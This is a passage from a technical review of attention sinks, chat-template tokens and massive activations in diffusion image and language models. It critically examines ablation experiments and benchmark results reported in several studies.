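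Wu and Summa leave open whether sinks serve a different function in SD3 or whether their prompts don't involve heads that work this way. One could search for such heads, which would attend to a sink on some prompts and to the content on others. Masking the sink only in those heads, on the prompts where their output is small, should increase that output and change the picture more than masking the same share of attention elsewhere.

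## Attention sinks in FLUX.1, Z-Image and diffusion language models

Wu and Summa's result could be specific to SD3. Li and colleagues ran similar tests on two other diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and on Infinity-2B, an autoregressive image generator. Infinity-2B produces image tokens in 13 stages rather than denoising the whole picture at once. It starts with a single token for the whole picture and ends with a fine grid, and each stage builds on the earlier ones.

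Blocking attention to the sinks barely changed the average scores of the two diffusion models, much as in SD3. Removing the attention heads with the strongest sinks lowered the scores more.

### Where the sinks are

Like Wu and Summa, Li and colleagues start from $m_j$, the average attention that token $j$ receives in a head. They call a token a sink if it receives more than 10 times the average for that head, or 100 times in Infinity-2B. They then rank the heads by how much of their attention goes to a single token:

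$$\kappa = \frac{\max_j m_j}{\sum_j m_j}$$

FLUX.1 works with 4,608 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would have a $\kappa$ of 0.02%. In each of the three models, only about 3% to 5% of heads concentrate strongly on one token.

The table gives the share of heads in which a position was the strongest sink, or one of the five strongest.

| Model | Position | Strongest sink | Among the top five |
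|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | Text token 7 | 12.95% | 32.26% |
| FLUX.1 | Last text token, next to the image | 6.05% | 23.06% |
| FLUX.1 | Bottom-left corner of the image | 3.04% | 18.33% |
| FLUX.1 | First token in the sequence | 0.32% | 0.56% |
| Z-Image | First text token, next to the image | 10.89% | 21.31% |
| Z-Image | Text token 13 places later | 11.62% | 32.49% |
| Z-Image | First token, the top-left corner of the image | 0.47% | 0.65% |
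| Infinity-2B | First token, for the whole picture | 37.52% | 100% |

The sinks that Li and colleagues describe as lying at the boundary between text and image are text tokens in both models, although FLUX.1 puts its text before the image and Z-Image puts it after. The most frequent sinks are therefore text tokens, as in SD3, but FLUX.1 also has many image sinks. Image tokens make up 41% of its strongest sinks early in denoising and 50% late, compared with 7% and 13% in Z-Image. As a result, masking the sinks removes a different mixture of information in each model.

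The same heads have strong sinks across different sets of prompts, but the sinks themselves may vary. Li and colleagues compared the short prompts of the GenEval benchmark with the longer, more detailed prompts of DPG-Bench. In FLUX.1, the strongest sink varied widely between prompts in 6.8% of heads on GenEval and 92.2% on DPG-Bench.

### Three interventions on the same heads

Li and colleagues separately tested three ablations on the 50 heads with the highest $\kappa$ in each model. The first subtracts 10 from a sink's attention score, which divides its weight relative to the other tokens by about 22,000. The second sets the sink's value vector to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The third removes the head's entire output.

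| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise attention to the sinks | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Zero the sinks' value vectors | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Remove the 50 heads | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

Each figure is the average percentage change in the GenEval, DPG-Bench, HPS-v2 and ImageReward scores. This is a crude summary. ImageReward can be negative, so a percentage change in it has no fixed meaning, and gains in one score can cancel losses in another.

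Such cancelling happened in the test mentioned earlier, which removed sink tokens from FLUX.1. GenEval fell by 2.3 points, but DPG-Bench and ImageReward rose slightly, so the average fell by only 0.59%. The removed tokens were at three fixed positions: text token 7, the last text token and the bottom-left corner. Removing them only in the first or second half of denoising still lowered GenEval, by 1.7 and 2.2 points respectively. Li and colleagues give no error margins for these scores, so some of the loss may be chance.

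The two benchmarks may disagree partly because sinks can change position between prompts. On GenEval, most sinks stay in place, so removing fixed positions removes many of them. On DPG-Bench, the position of the strongest sink in most heads varies with the prompt, so the same ablation may often miss it. The unchanged DPG-Bench score is therefore weak evidence that FLUX.1 can do without its sinks on long prompts.

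Zeroing the sinks' values did slightly more damage than penalising attention to them. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry useful information. They may be right, but zeroing also changes a head's output more than penalising attention does whenever the sink's value vector resembles that head's usual output.

Infinity-2B depends much more on its main sink, the first token. When Li and colleagues removed this token from the start, GenEval fell from 64.56 to 11.37. Removing it only from the fourth stage onwards left GenEval at 62.90, although DPG-Bench still fell from 81.84 to 73.87. The token is the model's first rough version of the whole picture, and all later stages build on it. Removing it would probably do severe damage even if it attracted no unusual attention, so the drop in GenEval does not show that the model needs a sink. Li and colleagues warn that their interventions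 do not separate the effect of being a sink from the other roles of these positions.

They also inserted one trainable register token among FLUX.1's image tokens, to give attention another place to go, and trained it with the original network frozen. GenEval rose from 67.14 to 68.85 and DPG-Bench from 83.67 to 84.01, but the register hardly displaced the existing sinks. The share of heads whose strongest sink was text token 7 fell from 12.95% to 12.44%, and the share for the image corner fell from 3.04% to 2.72%. The register was the strongest sink in only 0.53% of heads. The better scores may have little to do with sinks, because a trained token that the whole network can use could also help the way a well-chosen addition to the prompt does.

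### Ablating a position and ablating a head

Penalising a sink and removing its head test different things. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on a sink whose value vector is zero, and the other tokens' value vectors average to $\bar o$. The head normally outputs $0.4\,\bar o$. Blocking the sink raises the output to $\bar o$, zeroing the sink's value leaves it at $0.4\,\bar o$, and removing the head reduces it to zero.

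If $\bar o$ carries information for later layers about which object should be red, both interventions on the sink preserve that information, and only removing the head deletes it. A head can rank high for its attention to a sink and still contribute useful information through its attention to other tokens. The 0.19% loss in FLUX.1 after penalising the sinks is therefore consistent with the 4.19% loss after removing their heads. The larger loss shows that the 50 heads contribute to the output, but not that the sinks do.

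Removing any 50 heads from a network may also do damage. For Z-Image, Li and colleagues compared the effect of removing the 50 heads with the highest $\kappa$ to that of removing 50 random heads (averaged over three draws) or the 50 with the lowest $\kappa$.

| Heads removed from Z-Image | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Average change in four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18 | 87.41 | – |
| 50 with the highest $\kappa$ | 72.94 | 87.06 | −2.36% |
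| 50 at random | 74.02 | 86.91 | −1.84% |
| 50 with the lowest $\kappa$ | 74.32 | 87.02 | −1.60% |

Removing random heads caused more than three-quarters as much loss as removing the sink heads. Li and colleagues conclude that the sink heads play a more significant role than other heads, but removing them caused only half a percentage point more loss, and the DPG-Bench score fell slightly more when random heads were removed. Judging such a small gap requires knowing how much the results varied across the three random draws.

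An experiment on video gave the opposite order. *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu et al., 2025) studied Mochi, a text-to-video model with 10 billion parameters. It defined a sink head as one where more than half of the tokens attend heavily to one position. Removing all the sink heads, about 4% of the total, preserved video quality, while removing the same number of other heads at random made it worse. The evidence is a handful of frames from one prompt, which is much weaker than a benchmark, but the damage from removing random heads is plain to see.

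The two studies may have selected different kinds of heads. In Mochi, most tokens attend to the sink, whose value vector is much shorter than other tokens'. Such a head outputs almost nothing, so removing it has almost no effect. Li and colleagues' ranking doesn't account for value vectors, so the heads it selected may still have a sizeable output. Wen and colleagues' result has some support from language models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three models, ablating the heads that concentrated most on the first token, one at a time, had little effect on a test of general knowledge.

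Measuring the size of each head's output before removing the head would help reconcile these results. If the output is nearly zero, a null result from removing the head is unsurprising and provides little evidence about the sink, which may be what keeps the output small. Blocking the sink in such heads would test that role, but Wen and colleagues did not do this.

### Layers that look alike but respond differently

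Layers can also be ablated one at a time, and in Mochi the effect of ablating one layer is a poor guide to the effect of ablating another. Wen and colleagues masked the smallest attention weights, which should be the safest to remove. They ran each denoising step normally to find the lowest 10% of weights in every head, then repeated the step without them. The videos became visibly worse, with blocky artefacts.

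Most of the damage came from masking two layers, 44 and 45. Masking the lowest 20% of the weights in either one alone clearly degraded the video, but doing the same in most other layers did no visible harm. When Wen and colleagues masked 70% of the weights in all the other layers, the videos remained reasonably good. The attention maps of the two sensitive layers looked no different from those of the other layers.

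The sensitive layers are not the ones with the most sinks. In layers 46 and 47, more than 80% of heads consistently have a sink, while layers 44 and 45 each typically have just one head with a sink. A null result for layers 5 and 10, two of the robust layers, would not have revealed that layer 44 is sensitive. Wu and Summa chose layers 6, 12 and 18 in SD3, and the layers between them could likewise behave differently.

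Wen and colleagues also found that a heavily attended token can carry most of the prompt. In Mochi, much of the attention that image tokens give to text goes to the first text token, a start marker. When they deleted the features of every other text token, the model still made a very similar video. Each text token can attend to the whole prompt in the language encoder, so the marker can contain a summary of it. Like the head tests, this result comes from a single published example, but it is a reason not to assume that a token with no meaning in the prompt has no content inside the network.

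### Moving sinks in diffusion language models

Some language models also generate by denoising. They start from a row of placeholders, called mask tokens. At each step they predict the missing words and fill in the predictions with the highest confidence scores. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) studies three of these models: LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and MMaDA-8B.

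The sinks in these models can move or disappear from one step to the next. LLaDA's sinks are often on punctuation, blank space or mask tokens, and shift right as the text fills up. Dream's sinks often start at the rightmost mask token and move left. MMaDA's sinks mostly stay in place.

Rulli and colleagues found the strongest sinks in each head and layer at one denoising step and blocked all attention to them at the next. Because the ablation covers every layer, a sink in an untouched layer can't make up for the loss, as it could when Wu and Summa masked sinks in at most three layers of SD3. But if a sink moves between the two steps, the ablation blocks its old position. The figures are the share of school-level maths problems (GSM8K) solved correctly.

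| Model | No masking | 1 sink masked | 5 masked | 10 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| MMaDA-8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (autoregressive) | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Masking one sink made Llama useless, while the diffusion models lost between one and three percentage points. Rulli and colleagues describe these losses as smaller than 1%, which doesn't fit Dream's drop from 0.82 to 0.79. With ten sinks masked, LLaDA lost 21 points and MMaDA lost 17. We can't tell how much of that loss is specific to sinks without comparing it to the loss from masking ten ordinary tokens.

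On a set of programming tasks, masking one sink did not lower the score of any of the three diffusion models, but Llama's score fell from 0.66 to zero. The margins of error were about three points, so the test could have missed a small loss.

The comparison with Llama is not exact, because Rulli and colleagues chose Llama's sinks using only the last token's attention. They reasoned that an autoregressive model can't shift its attention as flexibly as a diffusion model. Still, a fall from 0.85 to 0.02 is far too large to result from this difference in method alone.

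They suggest two reasons for the difference. Tokens in a diffusion model can attend in both directions, so they have other routes to the same information. Also, if masking a sink makes the model less confident about a word, the model can postpone that word and fill in easier ones first. If the second explanation is right, masking should do more harm when the model has to fill in words in a fixed order, but they did not test this. The second explanation also can't account for the results for FLUX.1 or SD3, which update every part of the picture at every step.

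The sinks in these language models also have short value vectors. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured an average length of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA. They also trained small diffusion language models with an extra token that served only as a sink. In a model with half a billion parameters, the extra token raised accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 44.70% to 55.47%. With the token's value vector fixed at zero in every layer, accuracy was 55.68%. Zeroing that vector in the trained model would change nothing, because it is already zero, yet the model is more accurate than the one trained without the token.

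### How much agreement between models adds

SD3, FLUX.1, Z-Image, the three diffusion language models and SDXL, which has a U-Net, all keep most of their average score when researchers block a few sinks. The SD3 result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of its training. The result also holds for quite different sinks, including text tokens in SD3, image corners in FLUX.1 and blank space in LLaDA.

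The studies' agreement is weaker evidence that the sinks are idle, because the two image studies share most of their tests. Both use GenEval's prompts, HPS-v2 and ImageReward. All four scores that Li and colleagues report measure how well a picture fits the prompt or how much people would like it. None measures how much the picture differs from the one the unmodified model makes from the same seed, the comparison in which Wu and Summa found the clearest effect.

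How much this matters can be estimated by extending the earlier calculation for a single null result. Suppose a sink is either idle in every model or has an effect in every model. Let $s$ be the probability that an effect, if there is one, is of a kind that the shared tests cannot detect, and let $r$ be the probability that a single study misses an effect its tests could detect. The probability that $n$ studies all miss a real effect is then

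$$q_n = s + (1-s)\,r^n$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, one study misses a real effect with probability 0.60, and three studies all miss it with probability 0.504. Starting from even odds, the probability that the sink is idle rises to about 62% after one null result and 66% after three. If the studies' blind spots were unrelated and each study still had a 0.60 chance of missing the effect, three null results would raise the probability to 82%. Testing more models reduces only the second term, while a different kind of test can reduce $s$.

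Changing the prompts can be enough to reveal an effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TSGate*, trained one image model normally and another with learned gates on its attention outputs, which strongly suppress sinks. Both were trained on captions in a fixed format with section headings. Their GenEval scores were almost identical, at 0.7861 and 0.7862. On the raw DPG-Bench prompts, which lack those headings, the model with gates scored 58.98 and the other 55.48. When the prompts followed the training format, the model with gates scored slightly lower, at 78.33 compared with 78.64.

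The gates do more than suppress sinks, so the gain on free-form prompts doesn't measure what sinks do. But a researcher who had tested only GenEval would have concluded that the gates didn't affect how well the model follows prompts. In the normally trained model, many of the sinks were headings and separators that recur in the caption format. These tokens receive over 20 times the attention of an average token and are absent from free-form prompts.

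## Chat-template tokens in Qwen-Image: replaceable at the input, used inside the network

Several of the models so far have attention sinks on separators and start markers. In Qwen-Image, similar tokens from the chat template receive most of the attention that the image gives to text. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Maohua Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing these tokens' content as they enter the backbone hardly changes most pictures, but interfering with them inside the backbone can destroy the object that the prompt asked for.

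### What a chat template adds to a prompt

Qwen-Image encodes its prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts pictures. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the developers chose it partly because its representations of language and images were already aligned. Chat models of this type take input formatted as a conversation, so the software wraps each prompt in a fixed template. The template begins with a system message, an instruction to describe the image's colours, shapes, textures and so on. The prompt follows, then a marker that ends the user's turn, then a marker and the word "assistant", which open a reply. The language model never writes that reply, because the image generator uses only the hidden states.

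The software discards the hidden states of the system message, so the backbone receives only those of the prompt tokens and the few template tokens that follow: the two markers, the word "assistant" and some line breaks.

In a language model like this, each token can attend only to earlier ones. The system message comes before the prompt, so its hidden states are the same for every prompt, though it can still affect how the model encodes the prompt. That effect seems to be small. *i1* (2026), which describes an openly documented image model, reports that adding the same system message raised the DPG-Bench score by 0.5 points with one encoder and 0.3 with another. The template tokens after the prompt can attend to all of it, so they could contain a summary of it.

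Li and colleagues measured attention on the 553 GenEval prompts, which average about eight tokens each. In Qwen-Image-2512, an updated version with 60 blocks and 1,440 attention heads, the template tokens receive about 76% of the attention that image tokens give to text. A template token gets about 5 times as much as a prompt token at the start of denoising and nearly 8 times as much at the end. The marker that ends the user's turn gets the most attention.

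Two other models show the same pattern. The template's share is 67% in Krea-2-Turbo and 92% in FLUX.2, which keeps the system message. The most attended text token in FLUX.2 is often the word "that" in this message. Because the message precedes the prompt, "that" should enter the backbone with the same content for every prompt, so it can't receive attention because of prompt information it had on entry. Li and colleagues did not test Qwen-Image's successor, which uses a newer encoder, Qwen3-VL (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026), but Krea-2-Turbo uses an encoder from that family with the same template.

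### Replacing the tokens at the entrance

To find out what the template tokens contain on entry, Li and colleagues averaged the tokens' encoder outputs over 100 prompts. They then replaced the template tokens of 40 other prompts with this average and left the prompt tokens alone. The similarity between the new picture and the original had a median of 0.99 and a mean of 0.93. In a related test, they used the template tokens of a different prompt, and the pictures kept the object from the original prompt.

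The gap between the median and the mean suggests that a few pictures changed a lot. For example, 34 pictures with a similarity of 0.99 and six with 0.59 would give these values. Li and colleagues show cases where using the average led to a different object, a different number of objects or a missing attribute. In the worst failures, the picture became a portrait of a person, which the model also produces from an empty prompt.

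Stronger classifier-free guidance mostly restored the right object. The guidance formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the average template weakens the prompt's effect on the prediction to a fraction $\lambda$ of its normal size:

$$\epsilon(x_t,c') - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) = \lambda\,\big(\epsilon(x_t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

Guidance multiplies this difference by $s$, so the prompt's total effect is $s\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and no guidance ($s = 1$), the prompt has half its normal effect, which may be too weak to produce the object. With $s = 4$, Qwen-Image's default, the prompt has twice the effect of an undamaged prompt without guidance. Guidance can therefore hide a loss of information if the test only checks whether the right object appears. In SD3, where Wu and Summa compared the pictures themselves, guidance made the effect of the ablation larger.

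Li and colleagues conclude that the template tokens carry only weak information about the prompt when they enter the backbone. But this ablation, like any mean ablation, keeps what the template tokens have in common across prompts, and it also leaves the tokens in place. Replacing a massive activation with its mean does the same. The network rarely needs the prompt-specific part of the template tokens' input, but it may still need the tokens.

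### Interfering with the tokens inside the backbone

For most of their internal experiments, Li and colleagues used a version of Qwen-Image trained to generate a picture in two steps, and ran only one of them, so no later step could repair the damage.

They generated one picture from "An apple" and another from "A banana". They then repeated the apple run, replacing the queries, keys and values of some attention heads with those from the banana run. They chose these heads by ranking all 1,440 by how much attention image tokens give to prompt tokens.

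When Li and colleagues began by copying the heads that attend most to the prompt, the picture drifted towards the default portrait. If those heads determined the object, copying them first should soon have produced a banana. When the researchers began with the heads that attend least to the prompt, the apple became a banana after they had copied about 18% of the heads.

A head's attention to the prompt is therefore a poor predictor of its influence on the object. The result is weaker evidence about the template tokens, because the copied queries, keys and values cover every token, including the image tokens. A head that attends little to the prompt may attend to the template tokens or only to other parts of the image.

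Li and colleagues therefore also copied the queries, keys and values of one kind of token at a time, in more and more blocks. Copying those of the template tokens changed the picture drastically when only a fraction of the blocks were included, while copying those of the prompt tokens left the apple almost unchanged until nearly every block was included.

Neither version of this experiment produced a banana. Even with all 60 blocks covered, the picture only moved towards the default portrait. If the template tokens alone determined the object, those from the banana run should have produced one. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens and especially the image tokens also carry part of the object's identity. Their evidence that the apple depends on undisturbed template tokens is stronger than their evidence that these tokens store its identity.

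To find where the template tokens get their information, another experiment blocked their attention to either the prompt or the image, first in block 1, then in blocks 1 and 2, and so on. Blocking attention to the prompt left the apple essentially unchanged. Blocking attention to the image had little effect in block 1 alone, but destroyed the apple when extended to block 2.

### From the prompt to the image, to the template and back

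Li and colleagues infer that information about the object takes an indirect route:

1. In block 1, the image tokens attend to the prompt tokens and take in information about the object.
2. In block 2, the template tokens attend to the image tokens and take in that information from them.
3. In later blocks, the image tokens attend to the template tokens and get it back.

The null result for block 1 fits this route. At the start of generation the image tokens contain only noise, so they have no useful information to pass to the template tokens yet. The attention measurements also fit, since attention from the image tokens to the template tokens is almost zero in the first block and peaks around block 20.

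The collapse after blocking attention to the image in only the first two blocks is harder to interpret. The template tokens could attend to the image again in the remaining 58 blocks, yet the object didn't return. Perhaps the template tokens need information from the image that early. But the blocking may also have done damage of its own, because a template token that can't attend to any image token has to put all its attention on a few text tokens. That is probably a much larger disturbance than losing access to the prompt.

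Letting the template tokens attend to image tokens from the banana run could separate these explanations. The template tokens would then receive a normal amount of information, but about the wrong object. If they pass on the object's identity, the picture should shift towards a banana, not towards the default portrait.

The order of events applies only to the first denoising step. Later steps start from an image that already contains the beginnings of an apple, so the template tokens could pick up the object's identity in block 1. The loop passes only the partly denoised image from one step to the next, and the text tokens start each step from the same encoder output. The template tokens can therefore hold information about the object only within a single call of the backbone, and they have to pick it up again at every step.

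### Why the two results are compatible

Let $r_0$ be the content of a template token on entry and $u$ what it later takes in from the image. Because each block adds to the residual stream, the token's content further along is

$$r = r_0 + u$$

Replacing the input with its average $\bar r_0$ gives $\bar r_0 + u$. The network still computes $u$, so if $r_0$ is nearly the same for every prompt, almost nothing changes. Blocking the token's attention to the image leaves $r_0$ in place and removes $u$. If later blocks use $u$ to keep the object an apple, the apple disappears. (In practice $u$ also depends on $r_0$, because a token's content determines its query. The average template keeps that query close to normal.)

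Replacing a token's input would be a sufficient test in SDXL, because its U-Net never changes the text tokens. Joint attention updates them, so a token that carries almost no information at the input can still become important inside the network.

*Padding Tone* (2025) had already found a similar contrast with padding tokens, which fill short prompts to a fixed length. In FLUX, replacing the padding at the encoder's output with tokens from a padding-only prompt barely changed the average CLIP-T score over 5,000 pictures. Keeping the original padding and replacing the prompt tokens gave a very low score, so the padding contained almost nothing about the prompt when it left the encoder.

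The researchers then replaced the tokens before every attention block at every denoising step to keep them from building up information.

| Original text tokens kept in FLUX | CLIP similarity to the prompt | CLIP similarity to the normal picture |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Prompt tokens only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.46 |

When only FLUX's padding tokens were kept, the pictures matched the prompt much better than when none of the original tokens were kept, so the padding had taken in relevant information inside the backbone. Replacing the padding left the prompt-match score at 0.33 but still changed the pictures. In the published examples, they lost visual features such as the cosy style of a living room.

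### Are the prompt-reading heads "causally inert"?

Li and colleagues also claim that some components are idle. In July 2026 they called the heads that attend most to the prompt "dispensable", and in a later version of the paper they called them "causally inert". The second claim is stronger because it means that the heads do nothing, not just that the model can manage without whatever work they do.

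Part of their evidence is that copying these heads from the banana run didn't produce a banana. But copying heads that did nothing would have left the apple unchanged, and in this experiment the picture drifted towards a portrait. The portrait may have appeared only after the copying reached heads further down the ranking. Even so, failing to transfer the banana doesn't show that the heads had no effect.

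Elsewhere, Li and colleagues interpret a similar null result differently. Of the roughly 270 heads that did most to turn the apple into a banana, 96 are in the middle forty blocks. Copying only those 96 left the apple almost unchanged, which Li and colleagues take to mean that the middle heads carry the object's identity forward without rewriting it. The copying experiment alone can't show why one group of heads is inert while the other carries information forward.

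Pruning provides the stronger evidence. Li and colleagues removed the heads that attend most to the prompt, all at once, during the last 80% of the denoising steps. Removing 360 of the 1,440 heads cuts joint-attention computation by $0.8 \times 360/1440 = 20\%$. HPSv3 in the table is a newer preference score of the same kind as HPS-v2.

| Heads removed | Computation saved | GenEval | HPSv3 | LPIPS |
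|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.1 | 9.56 | – |
| 216 | 12.0% | 75.8 | 9.47 | 0.21 |
| 288 | 16.0% | 75.5 | 9.29 | 0.29 |
| 360 | 20.0% | 74.7 | 8.76 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 22.2% | 74.0 | 8.44 | 0.40 |

Removing a quarter of the heads lowers the GenEval score by 1.4 points. GenEval normally uses four pictures per prompt, which gives a sampling error of about 0.9 points for a score near 76, so this drop alone could almost be chance. But the score falls steadily as more heads are removed, which suggests that the drop is real. The overall score is the average of six task scores, so the drop could come entirely from an 8.4-point loss on one task, such as counting.

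The other two measures give less support for calling the heads inert. HPSv3 falls by 8%, and an LPIPS of 0.39 means the pictures look clearly different from the originals. This LPIPS is higher than any in Wu and Summa's main experiment on SD3, although the models differ.

The choice of heads matters a great deal. Li and colleagues also removed 288 heads chosen in other ways:

| How they chose the 288 heads | GenEval | HPSv3 |
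|---|---|---|
| Most attention to the prompt | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| Most attention to the template | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| At random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

This is good evidence that the prompt-reading heads are easier to remove than most, and that the test can detect damage. But the comparison with random heads makes them look especially harmless. Li and colleagues found another group of heads, whose attention stays almost entirely among the image tokens. Removing even a small fraction of these breaks the picture into incoherent patches, and a random fifth of all heads will almost certainly include some of them. The heads that attend most to the template are a fairer comparison. Removing those lowers the score by 6.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the prompt-reading heads.

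#### Early steps

Li and colleagues kept all heads during the first fifth of the steps, because those steps are more sensitive and determine which object appears. When pruning begins, the partly denoised image already contains the object, and the backbone can continue from there. The prompt-reading heads may already have had most of their effect by then. Removing them only during the first fifth would test this.

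#### Long prompts

The pruning scores come from GenEval, whose prompts are short and simple, such as "a photo of two ovens". A longer prompt may specify lettering or the texture of a fabric, which form later than the object. If the late steps use the prompt for such details, losing those details would barely change the GenEval score. Blocking sinks in FLUX.1 affected GenEval and DPG-Bench differently, so a result on short prompts may not hold for long ones.

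Work on other models suggests that later blocks can use the prompt. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise from a text token's hidden state whether it was a noun, an adjective, a number or a spatial term. In SD3, SD3.5 and FLUX.1, the classifiers became less accurate with each successive stage of the backbone, most of all for spatial terms. Adding text features from early blocks back into later ones raised the GenEval score by 6.5% in SD3.5 and 5.6% in FLUX.1.

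If the same happens in Qwen-Image, some prompt-reading heads may have little effect because the tokens they attend to have lost much of their detail. Removing such a head would normally change little, but it could matter if that detail were restored. The head would therefore not be functionally idle, because the definition also covers other states of the network.

*TexTailor* (Binglei Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also provides some direct evidence from Qwen-Image. It amplified only the words for a requested attribute, such as "red apple", by a factor of 1.5 in five of the first 28 blocks. On another benchmark, the colour score rose from 0.855 to 0.869 and the counting score from 0.741 to 0.762. These gains are small and reported without error margins, but they suggest that the strength of the prompt tokens inside the backbone still matters. The experiment does not identify the heads responsible,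 which may differ from those that Maohua Li and colleagues pruned.

#### Heads that can replace one another

*TexTailor* also tested how much each block of Qwen-Image needs the text by setting all text tokens to zero in one block at a time. This did damage mainly when done in the first or last few blocks. The paper suggests that later parts of the network compensate for a disruption in the middle. It didn't measure this, but the result is a reason not to judge the role of text from one block at a time.

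Pruning 360 heads together would have exposed any duplication among them. But 1,080 heads remain, and some of those also attend to the prompt.

The loss per head grows as more heads are removed. Removing the first 216 lowered the GenEval score by 0.3 points, the next 72 by another 0.3, the next 72 by 0.8, and the last 40 by 0.7. The heads further down the ranking may simply matter more, or they may have been compensating for the heads already removed. Removing only the heads ranked 289 to 360 would help to decide. If the score fell by about 0.8 points, the first explanation would be enough, while a much smaller loss would point to compensation.

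The same reasoning applies to the two routes that can carry information about the object to the image, the prompt and the template. Removing the 288 heads that attend most to the prompt lowers the score by 0.6 points, and removing the 288 that attend most to the template lowers it by 6.5. If the two sets don't overlap and their effects are independent, removing both should lower it by about 7.1. A much larger drop would suggest that the template route had been compensating for the missing prompt-reading heads.

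## Channels with very large activations: how the choice of ablation changes the verdict

Replacing the template tokens' input in Qwen-Image with an average kept whatever those tokens have in common across prompts, and most pictures stayed intact. In language models, the same kind of replacement can leave performance unchanged even when the model depends completely on the replaced part. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. Setting four of these "massive activations" to zero ruined a model with 7 billion parameters, but it performed as well as before when the same four were set to their average values.

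Diffusion transformers also have massive activations in a few fixed channels, where a channel is one position in the vector of every token. One research group zeroed such channels and reported that the pictures lose fine detail but keep their content, while another reported that generation collapses. The groups chose different channels, and only one zeroed them in every block.

### Zeros and means in language models

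When LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, the token vectors between two layers contain about 40,000 numbers. Their median size is about 0.2, but the largest exceeds 2,500. At most four of these numbers are massive, and they lie in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly after layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run as usual. They then measured average accuracy on five question-answering tests and perplexity, which reflects prediction error on ordinary text.

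| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | Accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so the models with zeroed activations had lost all their ability to answer. In CLIP's vision transformer, accuracy also dropped sharply when the activations were set to zero, but negligibly when they were replaced with the mean.

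Mean ablation removes only an activation's variation across inputs, so the null result with the mean shows that this variation is unimportant. It leaves a constant activation unchanged, even if the network cannot work without that activation. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations in this way, as fixed but important biases.

They also trained a small GPT-2 with extra learned biases in its attention layers. It developed no massive activations and performed as well as a standard GPT-2. LLaMA2 depends on its massive activations, but a network trained with such biases can work without them.

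Zeroing massive activations does not always do damage. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on 17 language models with massive activations. On one collection of text, zeroing them raised perplexity at least tenfold in nine models and by about 11% or less in the other eight. Replacing them with their mean was almost always harmless.

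Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell the two groups apart, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where the activations appear abruptly in the first layers. The design of the test may partly explain this. If one layer produces the whole value, zeroing it there removes all of it. In models such as OPT and Phi-2, the value builds up over many layers, so later layers still add the rest after it is zeroed at its first appearance. Some of the ablations may have been harmless because they were incomplete.

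### How one channel affects all the others

A massive activation can influence the network without carrying any information of its own. Language models normalise the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP, as well as at the end of the network, rescaling each token separately. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations as acting like extra parameters through this normalisation.

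Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) shows how strong this effect could be. Its token vectors have 1,536 channels, one of which has a value of about 150. Suppose all the others have a size of 1. The divisor is then approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{150^2 + 1535}{1536}} \approx 4.0$$

Zeroing the large channel reduces the divisor to 1.0, which makes the other 1,535 channels four times as large in the next layer's input. If the image gets worse, the cause may be this distortion rather than the loss of information in the channel.

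Setting the channel to its mean would leave the divisor nearly unchanged. One could also zero the channel but hold the divisor at its original value, as Rushing and Nanda did with the final normalisation in language models. None of the diffusion studies reports either test.

### The diffusion experiments

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied SD3, SD3.5 and FLUX.1 in *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*. In these models, the very large activations occur in every image token, but only in one or two channels. In SD3, the channel is 810, although an appendix gives 293 as the example.

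Gan and colleagues traced the large values to the learned scale $g_\ell$ that multiplies each block's output before it enters the residual stream. A small network computes this scale, one number per channel, from the timestep and the prompt. In SD3, the scale is especially large for channel 810. Across 1,000 prompts, its activation stayed close to 150 regardless of the text, but it grew steadily as the noise decreased.

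The researchers then zeroed the channel in the output of a single block. The published pictures keep their objects, colours and layout but lose texture and small features such as eyes and hair.

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, zeroed the channels with the largest average values in all layers and at all denoising steps. Every score they used dropped sharply across five models. They also moved the values of such channels from one picture's generation into another's, a method they call activation transport.

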